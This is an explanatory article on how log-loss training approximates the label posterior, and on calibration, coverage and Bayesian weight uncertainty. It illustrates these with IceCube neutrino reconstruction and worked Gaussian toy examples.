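# Supervised training losses as approximate posterior inference, and the calibration of neural-network predictions

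## Labels, posteriors, losses and calibration

Supervised learning fits a neural network to examples that pair an input x with a correct answer z, called the label. The input might be a photograph and the label "cat", or the input might be a detector recording and the label the energy of the particle that produced it. Training adjusts the network's weights φ to lower a loss, which measures how badly the outputs match the labels. We can interpret the output as a guess and the loss as a penalty for error. We can also interpret the output as a probability distribution over labels, and training as moving that distribution towards the one given by Bayes' theorem. If the second interpretation is right, a trained network provides both an answer and an estimate of how uncertain that answer is. The reliability of this estimate depends on calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and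 observed frequencies.

### A neutrino alert and its error region

IceCube, an observatory at the South Pole, detects neutrinos with light sensors spread through a cubic kilometre of glacial ice. Neutrinos pass through almost everything, but occasionally one hits the ice and produces charged particles that give off light. Physicists use the pattern of light to work out where the neutrino came from. If it probably came from a distant cosmic source, the observatory sends out a public alert so that other telescopes can search the same patch of sky. According to Sommani and Yuan (2025), in *Improvements in the Reconstruction of IceCube Realtime Alerts*, a first notice goes out within about a minute and an updated direction follows within a few hours. The updated direction comes with two regions of sky, which should contain the true direction about 50% and 90% of the time.

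These regions vary too much in size for a single error figure to describe them all. *Lepto-hadronic modeling of blazars associated with well-reconstructed high-energy neutrino events* (2026) starts from 394 IceCube events whose 90% regions range from 0.15 square degrees, slightly less than the full moon covers, to 721 square degrees, about a sixtieth of the sky.

Astronomers' conclusions also depend on where the edges of the error regions fall. In *IceCat-2* (2025), Zegarelli, Franckowiak and colleagues reprocessed past alerts with better methods and got much smaller regions. Earlier work had linked neutrinos to several suspected cases of a black hole tearing a star apart, but these now fall well outside the regions. The best-known candidate source, the galaxy TXS 0506+056, is still in its neutrino's 90% region but no longer in the 50% region. *Identifying multiplets of IceCube alert events*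 (2025) cites an analysis that found a 3.2-sigma correlation between alerts and one class of galaxy with the error areas enlarged by a factor of 1.3.

The careful way to compute a region is to scan the sky and work out how well each direction explains the recorded light. Abbasi, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) say in *Neural posterior estimation of the neutrino direction in IceCube* that this can take up to several hours per event. A network that maps the light straight to a direction is far quicker, but they note that such networks typically output a single direction or assume Gaussian (bell-shaped) errors.

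Glaser, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Deep-learning-based reconstruction of the neutrino direction and energy*, trained single-point networks for radio antennas buried in the ice. They trained the energy network to minimize the mean squared error, the average of (ẑ − z)² over the training examples, where ẑ is the network's single output. On simulated test events, the predictions scattered around the true energies by about a factor of two. This factor describes the test set as a whole, and the network gives no uncertainty for an individual event, whether its signal was clear or almost lost in noise.

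Physicists have gradually added uncertainty estimates to the networks that reconstruct neutrino events. The network in *A Convolutional Neural Network based Cascade Reconstruction for the IceCube Neutrino Observatory* (2021) begins training on squared error, with a separate sub-network to estimate the size of the error, and later switches to a Gaussian loss that covers both the prediction and the error estimate. In *Event Reconstruction for Radio-Based In-Ice Neutrino Detectors with Neural Posterior Estimation* (2025), Heyer, Glaser and colleagues built a network that outputs a full distribution over direction and energy for each event. They did this because, with radio antennas, the uncertainty in direction is often shaped like part of a ring on the sky, which a Gaussian fits badly.

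### Prior, likelihood and posterior

A much smaller problem with an exact answer is enough to define the terms. Let the label z be a single number drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0, 1). The input is x = z + ε, where the noise ε is independent of z and also drawn from N(0, 1). For example, z could be a true quantity and x the reading on a crude instrument. The task is to infer z from x.

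The joint distribution gives the probability (for continuous quantities, the probability density) of every pairing of input and label. It splits in two ways, with the vertical bar standing for "given":

p(x, z) = p(z) p(x|z) = p(x) p(z|x)

The prior is the distribution of labels before anyone looks at the input:

p(z) = N(0, 1)

The likelihood describes which inputs a given label tends to produce:

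p(x|z) = N(z, 1)

The posterior runs the other way, from the input back to the label, and Bayes' theorem supplies it:

p(z|x) = p(x|z) p(z) / p(x)

The denominator p(x), the evidence, only makes the probabilities add up to one. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) illustrates the terms with a falling feather. Physics and a model of the stopwatch's error give the probability of each fall time for a given strength of gravity, which is the likelihood. An experimenter who has measured one fall time wants the probability of each strength of gravity given that time, which is the posterior, and also needs a prior to compute it.

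The label posterior p(z|x) is how often each label z occurs among examples with input x. Frequentist statisticians object to assigning probabilities to fixed quantities, such as the strength of gravity, but this objection mostly doesn't apply to labels, which vary from example to example. The prior is likewise the distribution of labels in the training data, which may differ from the intended one. Heyer and colleagues simulated neutrinos arriving evenly from all directions, but the events that triggered the simulated detector, and so entered the training set, cluster at moderate angles from the vertical. A network trained on these events learns a posterior that incorporates the clustered prior.

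For the toy problem the posterior takes three lines. Multiply prior and likelihood, leaving out constants:

p(z|x) ∝ exp(−z²/2) · exp(−(x − z)²/2)

Collect the terms in z by completing the square:

z²/2 + (x − z)²/2 = (z − x/2)² + x²/4

The term x²/4 does not involve z, so it affects only the overall scale. A Gaussian with mean m and variance v has the shape exp(−(z − m)²/(2v)), and matching the two gives m = x/2 and v = 1/2:

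p(z|x) = N(x/2, 1/2)

The standard deviation is √(1/2), or about 0.71. A Gaussian has 68% of its probability within one standard deviation of its mean, so the 68% region is x/2 ± 0.71. For a reading of x = 2, the best single answer is 1, and the region runs from 0.29 to 1.71. The answer is halfway between the reading and zero because the prior and the instrument are equally informative, and noise probably accounts for part of a reading as high as 2.

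### Log loss and KL divergence

Suppose now that nobody knows the formula and a network has to learn it from N labelled pairs. For each input the network outputs a distribution q_φ(z|x). The log loss scores that output by the probability it gave to the labels that actually occurred:

L(φ) = −(1/N) Σ log q_φ(zᵢ|xᵢ)

The loss is low when the model assigns high probability to the true label, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Computing the loss requires only the labelled pairs.

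The Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, by contrast, compares the output with the true posterior directly:

D(p ‖ q_φ) = ∫ p(z|x) log [ p(z|x) / q_φ(z|x) ] dz

The forward KL divergence, which averages over the true distribution, is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Swapping p and q_φ gives the reverse version, which usually has a different value. Neither can be computed for a real telescope, because p(z|x) is unknown. But the log loss, averaged over the joint distribution, differs from the average forward divergence only by a constant. Thiele (2026), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology*, identifies that constant as the expected entropy of the posterior, roughly the uncertainty about z that remains even for someone who knows the posterior exactly. In the toy problem it is 1.07 (with natural logarithms), and no output distribution can achieve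 a lower average log loss.

### Coverage, calibration and accuracy

A credible region at level c is a set C of label values that holds a share c of the predicted probability:

∫_C q_φ(z|x) dz = c

Many sets satisfy this. Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, take the smallest, which for a Gaussian is the interval centred on the mean. The definition involves only the network's own output, so a region can hold 68% of the predicted probability and still miss the truth most of the time. Expected coverage brings in the truth. It is the share of pairs, over the joint distribution, whose true label lies in the region:

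coverage(c) = E_p(x,z) [ 1{z ∈ C_c(x)} ]

Here E is the average and the bracket counts 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. The regions are calibrated if

coverage(c) = c for every level c

Calibration means the same thing for class labels. Of all the photographs to which a calibrated network gives a 70% chance of "cat", 70% show cats. A network is overconfident if its regions contain the truth less often than stated, and conservative if they contain it at least as often as stated.

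Accuracy, unlike calibration, is how close the single best answer comes to the truth. The table shows both for four possible outputs in the toy problem, along with the average log loss. The typical error is the root-mean-square distance from the centre of the output to the true label.

| Output for input x | Typical error of the centre | Truth inside the 68% region | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
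| N(x/2, 1/2), the exact posterior | 0.71 | 68% | 1.07 |
| N(x/2, 1/8), half as wide | 0.71 | 38% | 1.88 |
| N(x/2, 2), twice as wide | 0.71 | 95% | 1.39 |
| N(0, 1), the prior | 1.00 | 68% | 1.42 |

The first three outputs have the same centre, so they are equally accurate, but their 68% regions contain the true value from 38% to 95% of the time. The prior is perfectly calibrated even though it ignores the input. Hermans and colleagues point out that this holds in general, which is why they want a measure of information gained alongside coverage. The log loss penalises both miscalibration and ignoring the input. The half-width output has a worse log loss than even the prior, because its overconfidence raises the loss more than its better centre lowers it.

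IceCube faced this trade-off with two conventional methods that don't use neural networks. Sommani and Yuan report that one gives regions two to three times smaller than the other. But it is less reliable than the other when the particle deposits a lot of energy in the ice, because its regions then tend to miss the true value too often. They estimate that at 50 TeV (tera-electronvolts, a unit of particle energy), more than a tenth of alerts would have a nominal 90% region with real coverage under 50%. IceCube therefore uses the method with smaller regions only below 50 TeV.

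Delaunoy argues that in science, regions that are too small do more harm than regions that are too large, because a small region can lead researchers to reject a true hypothesis, while with a large one they merely fail to reject a false one. That seems right, but large regions have drawbacks too. The 2026 blazar study dropped every event whose 90% region exceeded 4.78 square degrees, to limit chance matches with catalogued objects, and kept 149 of its 394 events. Under a limit like that, needlessly large regions would cause good events to be dropped.

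### Two separate questions

Minimising log loss brings the network's output close to the label posterior, within the set of distributions the network can output. This is a mathematical property of the loss. Abbasi and colleagues extend this result to squared error, which they treat as a special case where the set is very restricted.

Whether a trained network's uncertainty is reliable depends on how flexible its output distribution is, how many examples it was trained on, when training stopped, and whether new data resemble the training data. The loss function does not settle any of these. Even when the exact posterior minimizes the loss, the trained network can output a different distribution, similar to the one in the half-width row of the table.

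Hermans and colleagues tested several algorithms on seven benchmark problems in simulation-based inference, where researchers infer a simulator's settings from data by learning from simulated pairs of settings and data. Every algorithm could produce overconfident regions, including one that trains a network on log loss to output the posterior directly.

Abbasi and colleagues derived their loss from the forward KL divergence and trained on about 7 million simulated showers (roundish bursts of light in the ice) and 12 million tracks (long streaks). Coverage was good at low energies. From a few hundred TeV upwards, the regions were too large for tracks and too small for showers. They attributed the undersized shower regions to a shortage of high-energy training examples.

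## Why minimising a supervised loss fits a posterior over labels

The average log loss differs from the average forward KL divergence only by a constant, which can be proved in a few lines. Glüsenkamp (2020), in *Unifying supervised learning and VAEs*, uses this proof to argue that ordinary supervised training is a form of variational inference, which means finding an approximate posterior by optimisation. (VAEs, or variational autoencoders, are networks that learn without labels.) He presents the proof as well known, and parts of the idea go back to the 1970s.

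### The argument step by step

1. The training pairs (xᵢ, zᵢ) are independent draws from the joint distribution p(x, z).

2. The network supplies a distribution over labels, q_φ(z|x). Multiplying it by some distribution over inputs, q(x), gives a model of whole pairs. The forward KL divergence measures how far this model is from the truth:

   D( p(x, z) ‖ q(x) q_φ(z|x) ) = E_p(x,z) [ log ( p(x, z) / ( q(x) q_φ(z|x) ) ) ]

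3. The joint distribution factorises as p(x, z) = p(x) p(z|x), and the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. The divergence therefore splits into a label term and an input term:

   D( p(x, z) ‖ q(x) q_φ(z|x) ) = E_p(x) [ D( p(z|x) ‖ q_φ(z|x) ) ] + D( p(x) ‖ q(x) )

4. The input term, D( p(x) ‖ q(x) ), does not contain φ, so training can ignore it. The best weights are those that minimise the label term, which is the average divergence between the true posterior and the network's output.

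5. The label term is itself a difference of two averages:

   E_p(x) [ D( p(z|x) ‖ q_φ(z|x) ) ] = E_p(x,z) [ log p(z|x) ] − E_p(x,z) [ log q_φ(z|x) ]

   The average of log p(z|x) does not contain φ either. That leaves −E_p(x,z) [ log q_φ(z|x) ] to minimise.

6. Nobody can compute that expectation for a real problem, but the training pairs provide an estimate of it. By the law of large numbers, the log loss L(φ) approaches it as the number of pairs grows.

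Rearranging the equation in step 5 shows what the loss consists of:

expected log loss = H(z|x) + E_p(x) [ D( p(z|x) ‖ q_φ(z|x) ) ]

Here H(z|x) = −E_p(x,z) [ log p(z|x) ] is the average entropy of the label posterior, which training can't change.

The divergence can't be negative. This follows from the inequality log u ≤ u − 1, which is an equality only at u = 1. Setting u = q_φ(z|x)/p(z|x) and averaging over p(z|x) gives

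−D( p(z|x) ‖ q_φ(z|x) ) ≤ ∫ q_φ(z|x) dz − ∫ p(z|x) dz = 1 − 1 = 0

So the expected loss can't fall below H(z|x), and it equals H(z|x) only if the network outputs the true posterior for practically every input that occurs. If the approximating family doesn't contain the true posterior, the member with the smallest average divergence from it has the lowest loss.

The divergence is forward because minimising it requires only samples from p, which a labelled dataset provides. Minimising the reverse divergence would require averaging over the network's own distribution and evaluating the unknown p(z|x) at every draw.

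Ignoring the input term is safe because the network doesn't model the inputs. If the same weights also produced a model of the inputs, q(x), improving q(x) could make the label posterior worse, and training would have to trade one off against the other.

The algebra is sound, but the two statements about data may not hold. A simulator can produce independent draws by design, while a collection of photographs may contain many near-copies of the same scene. The law of large numbers applies to weights fixed in advance, but training chooses the weights after seeing the data. A flexible enough network could put a narrow spike of probability on each training label, which would lower the training loss without limit and ruin the output for new inputs.

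### The loss in the toy problem

In the toy problem, where the reading x is the label z plus noise, the exact posterior is N(x/2, 1/2). A Gaussian with variance v has entropy ½ ln(2πe·v), so

H(z|x) = ½ ln(πe) ≈ 1.072 nats

This is the lowest possible loss. A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.

The expected loss of a network that always outputs the prior, N(0, 1), is

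½ ln(2π) + ½ E[z²] ≈ 0.919 + 0.5 = 1.419 nats

The gap between the two losses is 0.347 nats, or ½ ln 2. According to the split of the loss, this should be the average divergence between posterior and prior. The standard formula for two Gaussians gives, for a single reading,

D( N(x/2, 1/2) ‖ N(0, 1) ) = ½ ln 2 − ¼ + x²/8

At x = 0 the divergence is about 0.10 nats, because the posterior has the same centre as the prior and is only narrower. It rises to 1.22 nats at x = 3. The readings have variance 2, so x²/8 averages ¼, which cancels the −¼ and leaves an average divergence of ½ ln 2.

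This average is also the mutual information between x and z, the amount by which seeing the reading reduces uncertainty about the label. One bit is ln 2 nats, so a reading in the toy problem carries half a bit of information about the true value. A network's loss can't be lower than the prior's by more than the mutual information. If it is 0.2 nats lower on fresh data, the inputs carry at least about 0.2 nats of information about the labels.

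You can't tell from the loss alone how close the network is to the posterior, because H(z|x) is usually unknown. A loss of 1.4 could come from a poor network on an easy problem or a perfect network on a harder one. Glüsenkamp avoided this problem by simulating a simplified two-dimensional neutrino detector whose likelihood he could write down, so he could compute the true posterior's loss and compare his networks' losses with it. Adding parameters to the part of the network that shapes the output distribution lowered the loss at first, but then the loss levelled off. He attributed the levelling off to the part of the network that reads in the light signals.

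### Cross-entropy and class probabilities

For class labels the log loss is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. The network computes an unrestricted score a_k for each class k, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

q_φ(k|x) = exp(a_k) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ)

Setting a_k = log p(k|x) reproduces any true posterior that gives every class a nonzero probability. The output probabilities can't be exactly zero, but they can get as close to zero as needed.

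Suppose that 70% of the photographs that look like a particular blurry one show cats, 20% show dogs and 10% show foxes. A network that outputs these probabilities has an expected loss of 0.80 nats on such photographs, which is the entropy of the posterior. A network that outputs 90%, 5% and 5% has an expected loss of 0.97 nats. Both networks predict "cat" and are right equally often, but the more confident one has an extra expected loss of 0.17 nats, which is its divergence from the posterior.

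For any one input, the softmax can produce almost any distribution over the labels. With continuous labels, the choice of loss can restrict the distribution severely. Squared error, for example, corresponds to a Gaussian of fixed width, so only the mean can vary. A classifier can still be wrong, because the same weights have to produce good scores for every input, and there may be too few weights to do that or too few examples to set them.

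Richard and Lippmann (1991), in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*, studied this on artificial problems with known posteriors. The input was a single number. In one problem, three classes had overlapping bell-curve distributions, and in the other, two classes had distributions with two peaks each. A network with 24 hidden nodes, trained on 4,000 examples per class, followed the true class probabilities closely. The estimates were worse with only 1,000 examples per class or only four hidden nodes.

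The networks did best on common inputs and worst on rare ones, as the derivation predicts, because the loss averages over p(x) and an error on a rare input barely affects it. On rare inputs, the output of one type of network fell quickly to zero whatever the true probability, another type behaved erratically, and the standard multilayer network did best.

Richard and Lippmann used squared error for most of these experiments. For classifiers, squared error has the posterior as its target too. If the desired output is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, an output y for class k has the expected squared error

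E[ (y − d)² | x ] = ( y − p(k|x) )² + p(k|x) ( 1 − p(k|x) )

where d is the desired output. The formula has the same structure as the log loss: a distance from the true posterior plus a term that training can't change. Richard and Lippmann also tried two logarithmic losses, including one they called normalized likelihood, which is the softmax cross-entropy of today. All three gave similar accuracy, though only after careful tuning of the training settings.

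### From classes to whole distributions

In 1991, Richard and Lippmann traced the two-class version of the result for classifiers to a 1973 textbook by Duda and Hart and cited seven more recent derivations. They restated it because many people who worked with neural networks didn't seem to know it. Some thought outputs well away from zero and one meant that the network needed more training, when the cause might be that the classes overlapped.

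For continuous labels, the network must output a density. In *Mixture Density Networks*, Bishop (1994) wrote the joint distribution of inputs x and targets z as p(x) times p(z|x), dropped p(x) because it doesn't depend on the weights, and trained the network to minimise the negative log-probability of the targets given the inputs. The density is a weighted sum of Gaussians. With a single-number label and three Gaussians, the network has nine outputs: a weight, a centre and a width for each Gaussian.

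Bishop had inverse problems in mind, such as finding the joint angles that put a robot's hand at a given point. Two quite different arm positions may both reach that point. A network trained by least squares outputs the average of the two, which may not reach it, whereas a mixture can have a peak at each.

*Fast ε-free Inference of Simulation Models with Bayesian Conditional Density Estimation* (Papamakarios and Murray, 2016) applied Bishop's networks to scientific simulators. One example simulates populations of predators and prey, with four unknown rates at which animals are born, die or get eaten. Such a simulator is easy to run, but nobody can write down its likelihood. The paper trains the network on pairs of parameters and simulated data to output a distribution over the parameters, a method now called neural posterior estimation.

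A proof that predates Glüsenkamp's paper by four years uses the joint KL divergence to show that the network's output converges to the posterior. It assumes unlimited simulations and a network that can represent the posterior.

They also tested the method on a linear regression with six unknown parameters, where the exact posterior is a known Gaussian, so they could calculate the KL divergence from the true posterior to the learned one. The closest approximations came from their best network and from a very long run of an older sampling method. On small samples, ordinary mixture density networks risked overfitting and becoming overconfident, because the average loss over the training data can be a poor estimate of the expected loss.

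Glüsenkamp extended the posterior interpretation to supervised learning as a whole, including networks that output a single number and train on squared error. In his account, such a network already performs Bayesian inference, but with a very crude approximation. He writes that researchers know the derivation but typically don't connect it to posterior inference. That seems fair for the physics networks he had in mind, which mostly produced single values. It is less fair to work on classifiers and simulators, where the connection had been made explicitly by Richard and Lippmann and by Papamakarios and Murray.

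In April 2026 Abbasi and colleagues repeated the derivation as the basis for IceCube's network for neutrino directions. Glüsenkamp is a co-author, so this isn't an independent endorsement, but it does apply the idea in a major experiment. The team calls the method "ELBO-free" variational inference. Traditional variational inference optimises the ELBO, or evidence lower bound, afresh for each observation. IceCube's approach is amortized, so after one round of training, a single pass through the network gives the posterior for any event.

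Abbasi and colleagues also explain how training handles quantities left out of the label. Each simulated neutrino has an energy and a position as well as a direction, but the labels contain only the direction. The training pairs are therefore draws from the joint distribution of light pattern and direction, with everything else varying freely, so the network learns a posterior for the direction that averages over all the energies and positions compatible with the light. A conventional likelihood fit must handle these extra unknowns explicitly for every event, which is one reason it is slow.

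### Is this only maximum likelihood?

A statistician might object that this is just maximum likelihood under a new name. The product of q_φ(zᵢ|xᵢ) over the training set is the likelihood of the weights, and minimising the log loss maximises it. Past work supports the objection, since Richard and Lippmann motivated the softmax version of the loss by maximum likelihood, Bishop derived his loss the same way, and Papamakarios and Murray describe their training step as maximum likelihood.

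Glüsenkamp concedes the point. He writes that both views are correct, but that the posterior interpretation is "more fruitful". The views are compatible because they concern different variables, as a small version of the toy network shows. Suppose the network can output only N(ax, s²), so that its weights are the two numbers a and s². Its expected loss is

½ ln(2πs²) + (1 − 2a + 2a²) / (2s²)

The minimum is at a = 1/2 and s² = 1/2. With unlimited data, these are the maximum-likelihood estimates of the weights. With these values, the output is N(x/2, 1/2), the posterior for the label. The calculation involves no prior over a or s², so it isn't Bayesian inference about the weights.

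Both interpretations lead to the same loss, gradients and trained network, so adopting the posterior view can't by itself improve the uncertainty estimates. Its value has to lie in what researchers do with the network. Glüsenkamp names testing the coverage of the regions, allowing for systematic uncertainties, and checking whether new data fit the model.

Physicists may not know exactly how much light a particle produces in their detector, which is a systematic uncertainty. If the network's output is a posterior under the simulated joint distribution, they can account for this uncertainty by varying the amount of light from one simulated event to the next. The training pairs then include the uncertainty, and so does the learned posterior, without any change to the loss.

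Richard and Lippmann had drawn similar practical conclusions for classifiers. For example, a machine that reads cheques can pass a digit to a human whenever no class has a high enough probability. They also proposed checking that the output for each class, averaged over the training data, matches the share of examples in that class. This check is weak, because a network that always outputs the prior also passes it.

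Calling the output a posterior seems useful mainly as a habit, because it makes the output's width harder to ignore. Glüsenkamp points out that physicists often ignored the uncertainty of their networks' outputs. The word isn't strictly necessary for any of this, since someone who thinks of the output as a conditional density fitted by maximum likelihood could do all the same things.

### Posteriors without a known prior

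Another objection is to the word "posterior". In a simulation, researchers choose the prior and the simulator defines the likelihood, and Bayes' theorem combines the two into a posterior. Nobody specifies a prior or a likelihood when people label photographs. The network learns the conditional distribution of the label given the photograph, and it is not obvious that calling this a posterior adds anything. Bishop wrote of "posterior probabilities" for classes but of a "conditional density" for continuous targets.

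Every joint distribution has a prior and a likelihood. For photographs, the likelihood is the distribution of photographs with a given label, and Bayes' theorem holds even if nobody can write that distribution down.

Richard and Lippmann showed that the factorisation lets the user replace the prior without retraining. The user divides each output by that class's share of the training data, multiplies by its share in the new setting, and rescales the results to add up to one. For example, if a network trained on equal numbers of cats and dogs gives a photograph a 70% chance of "cat", the corrected figure is about 21% in a place where only 10% of the animals are cats. The user can make this correction just by counting labels to estimate both shares, provided that the cats in the new setting look like those in the old one. Richard and Lippmann report that in speech recognition, dividing the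 outputs by the training shares before combining them greatly reduced word errors.

The objection is stronger when applied to what the posterior describes. A simulation labels each particle with its true direction, but the labels in a human-labelled dataset are whatever the annotators wrote. If 30% of annotators would mistake the cat in a blurry photograph for a dog, the expected log loss is lowest for an output of 70% "cat", even if the animal is known to be a cat. The network's uncertainty is then partly uncertainty about annotators. Without a simulator or a known likelihood, there is also no exact posterior to compare the output with, unlike in Papamakarios and Murray's regression problem, so any check has to rely on the labels alone.

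## How this differs from Bayesian inference over weights and from variational autoencoders

In the toy problem, a network that outputs N(ax, s²) matches the label posterior when a = 1/2 and s² = 1/2. Unlimited training data would lead to those values. Ten training pairs could easily lead to a = 0.4 or a = 0.6, and the output distribution would not account for the error in a. Bayesian neural networks address this kind of error by putting a probability distribution over the weights. The resulting posterior over weights is different from the posterior over labels that training with the log loss approximates.

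Variational autoencoders learn from unlabelled inputs. Glüsenkamp derives their loss from the same joint KL divergence as the supervised loss, but he has to swap the two distributions inside the divergence. The swap makes a large difference when the approximating family is too simple.

### Label posterior and weight posterior

Let T be the training set of N labelled pairs. Bayes' theorem gives the weight posterior as

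p(φ|T) ∝ p(φ) Π q_φ(zᵢ|xᵢ)

where p(φ) is a prior over weights that the researcher chooses. A full Bayesian prediction averages the network's output over all possible weights, in proportion to their posterior probability:

p(z|x, T) = ∫ q_φ(z|x) p(φ|T) dφ

Ordinary training produces a single value of the weights, φ̂, and predictions use only q_φ̂(z|x). This treats the weight posterior as a point mass at φ̂.

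The toy problem is simple enough to do the integral. Suppose the variance is already fixed at its correct value of 1/2, so that the network outputs N(ax, 1/2) and only a is unknown. With a flat prior, the weight posterior for a is a Gaussian centred on the least-squares estimate â, with a variance of about 1/(4N). Averaging the output over it gives

p(z|x, T) = N( âx, 1/2 + x²/(4N) )

The 1/2 is aleatoric uncertainty, the noise in the data that no amount of training removes. The x²/(4N) term is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having limited data. With ten training pairs and an unusually high reading of x = 4, the variance is 0.9 instead of 0.5. With a thousand pairs it is 0.504, and a single network does almost as well as the full average.

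Glüsenkamp sets aside Bayesian neural networks, dropout and ensembles because they "model a posterior over network weights, not over the actual physics parameters". They do approximate a posterior over weights, but the objection goes too far, because the integral above turns that posterior into a distribution over labels. The objection does hold when each network in the average outputs only a single number, because the spread between networks then reflects uncertainty about the weights but not the noise in the labels. In the toy problem with ten pairs and x = 2, that spread gives a 68% interval of ±0.32, which contains the true label only 32% of the time. More training data would narrow the interval further without making the labels less noisy.

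A single network trained on log loss has the opposite limitation. It can represent noise in the data but not the uncertainty that comes from limited training data. This may matter for IceCube's high-energy showers, where Abbasi and colleagues attributed overly small regions to a shortage of training examples.

### Approximating the weight posterior

The integral has one dimension per weight, and IceCube's networks have a few million weights. Nobody can compute it exactly, so researchers use approximations that require less computation.

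The cheapest keeps only the most probable weights, called the maximum a posteriori estimate. Taking the negative logarithm of the weight posterior and dividing by N gives

−(1/N) log p(φ|T) = L(φ) − (1/N) log p(φ) + constant

If the prior on each weight is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance τ², the prior term becomes |φ|²/(2Nτ²). This has the same form as weight decay, a common penalty λ|φ|² that pulls weights towards zero. Training on log loss with weight decay therefore finds the maximum a posteriori estimate for a prior of variance τ² = 1/(2Nλ).

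The factor of N, the number of training examples, is easy to omit from the prior variance. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) pairs an average loss with a prior variance of 1/(2λ), which would be right for a summed loss. For an average loss, the variance is 1/(2Nλ). With a million examples and λ = 0.0001, the prior's standard deviation is about 0.07 per weight, but the formula without N gives 71. With either formula, training produces a single set of weights. Weight decay can improve those weights, but the prediction still doesn't account for uncertainty about them.

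#### Gradient descent as a sampler

Stochastic gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly moving its weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Each step estimates that direction from a random batch of B examples, so the steps are noisy. If the learning rate, or step size, stays constant, the weights approach a minimum and then keep fluctuating around it. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) proposed treating these fluctuating weights as samples from the weight posterior.

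For one weight, the argument needs two numbers. Let A be the curvature of the average loss at the minimum, and let C be the variance of the gradient from one example to the next. With learning rate ε, the two variances are

wandering weight: εC / (2BA)

weight posterior: 1 / (NA)

The two variances are equal when the learning rate is ε = 2B/(NC). Doubling the learning rate would double the variance. With many weights, one learning rate generally can't match the posterior in every direction. Mandt and colleagues show that the best compromise has the same formula, with C as the gradient variance averaged over the weights.

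The result rests on four assumptions:

- The gradient noise is Gaussian.
- Its variance is constant near the minimum.
- The steps are small enough to approximate continuous motion.
- The loss is close to a quadratic bowl in the region where the weights wander.

Mandt and colleagues checked the predicted spread on a linear regression with wine-quality data, and it closely matched the observed one.

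Deep networks fit the assumptions less well. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) points out that their gradient noise differs between directions and changes as the weights move. Their losses also have flat directions, where gradient descent can get stuck but a Bayesian learner would not. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) argue in *Almost Bayesian* that, under reasonable training settings, the weights still end up following a tempered weight posterior, which is sharper or flatter than the exact one. This tempered posterior covers only the neighbourhood that training can reach.

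IceCube's 2026 paper uses both kinds of posterior. Its loss comes from the label posterior, while its final learning rate comes from the weight posterior. Abbasi and colleagues lower the rate during training towards

η = 2B/N

and cite the sampling interpretation of gradient descent as the reason. With their batch size of 80, the formula gives about 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ for the 7 million showers and 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ for the 12 million tracks.

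This rule matches the one from Mandt and colleagues only if the average gradient variance C is 1. IceCube also trains with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step according to its recent gradients, so the formula for plain gradient descent doesn't directly apply. The rule therefore seems best understood as a sensible heuristic.

IceCube doesn't use the spread of the weights either. For tracks, the team trains for a few hundred thousand extra steps at the final learning rate and averages the weights over those steps. This produces one network, whose weights lie near the centre of the region that training wanders through. To approximate the Bayesian integral, they would have to average the predictions of many networks with different weights instead. For showers, they usually stop early because of overfitting and use the averaged weights from the point with the best validation loss.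 In both cases, the regions on the sky come from a single set of weights.

#### Ensembles and dropout

An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately from different random initial weights. Averaging their output distributions roughly approximates the integral over the weight posterior, using K networks in place of the full posterior. Separate runs tend to end near different minima, so an ensemble covers possibilities that a single run staying near one minimum would miss. If each network outputs a full distribution, the average reflects both noise in the data and uncertainty about the weights.

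Averaging can't make the expected log loss worse than that of a typical member. For any true distribution p and average output q̄,

(1/K) Σ D( p ‖ q_k ) = D( p ‖ q̄ ) + gain

where the gain is never negative, and is zero only if the members agree. Suppose 70% of photographs like a given one show cats, and two networks give "cat" a probability of 90% and 50%. Their divergences from the truth are 0.15 and 0.08 nats, but their average is exactly right. If both networks gave 90%, averaging would change nothing. An ensemble can reveal errors that differ between its members, but not errors they share.

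Dropout takes less computation because it needs only one network. During training, it switches off a random share of the network's internal units at each step. Some researchers leave it on when making predictions and run the same input many times, each time with different units switched off. They use the variation between runs as a rough estimate of ignorance.

IceCube's training includes a similar-looking step with a different purpose. The team removes the readings of a random number of light sensors from a randomly chosen half of the training examples. This changes the input x but not the weights, so the network learns label posteriors for events with partial data. Abbasi and colleagues call it "probabilistic regularization" because Bayes' theorem also gives a valid posterior when some of the independent readings are missing.

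Bayesian networks and ensembles can also serve as repairs for overconfidence; Delaunoy, for example, reports that Bayesian networks reduce it in simulation-based inference.

### When the input is a whole dataset

The log loss can produce a prediction that already averages over ignorance, without anyone computing a weight posterior. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues introduced the method in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021). Their prior-data fitted networks take an entire labelled dataset as part of the input. Pretraining repeats three steps, millions of times:

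1. Draw a data-generating process from a prior that the designer has chosen. In a version of the toy problem, this would mean drawing a slope a.
2. Use that process to generate a small dataset T of labelled pairs, plus one more pair (x, z).
3. Give the network T and x, and score its output by −log q_φ(z|x, T).

The proof from the previous section applies without change if the pair (x, T) takes the place of x. The output with the lowest expected loss is the true distribution of z given everything in the input:

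p(z|x, T) = ∫ p(z|x, a) p(a|T) da

This is the full Bayesian prediction for the small model, called the posterior predictive distribution. The network averages over a because a varies between training examples and is not part of the label. IceCube's network averages over neutrino energies for the same reason. In the toy problem with a broad prior on the slope, a perfect prior-data fitted network would output N(âx, 1/2 + x²/(4N)), where x²/(4N) comes from uncertainty about the slope. It would do this for a new dataset in a single pass, with no further training.

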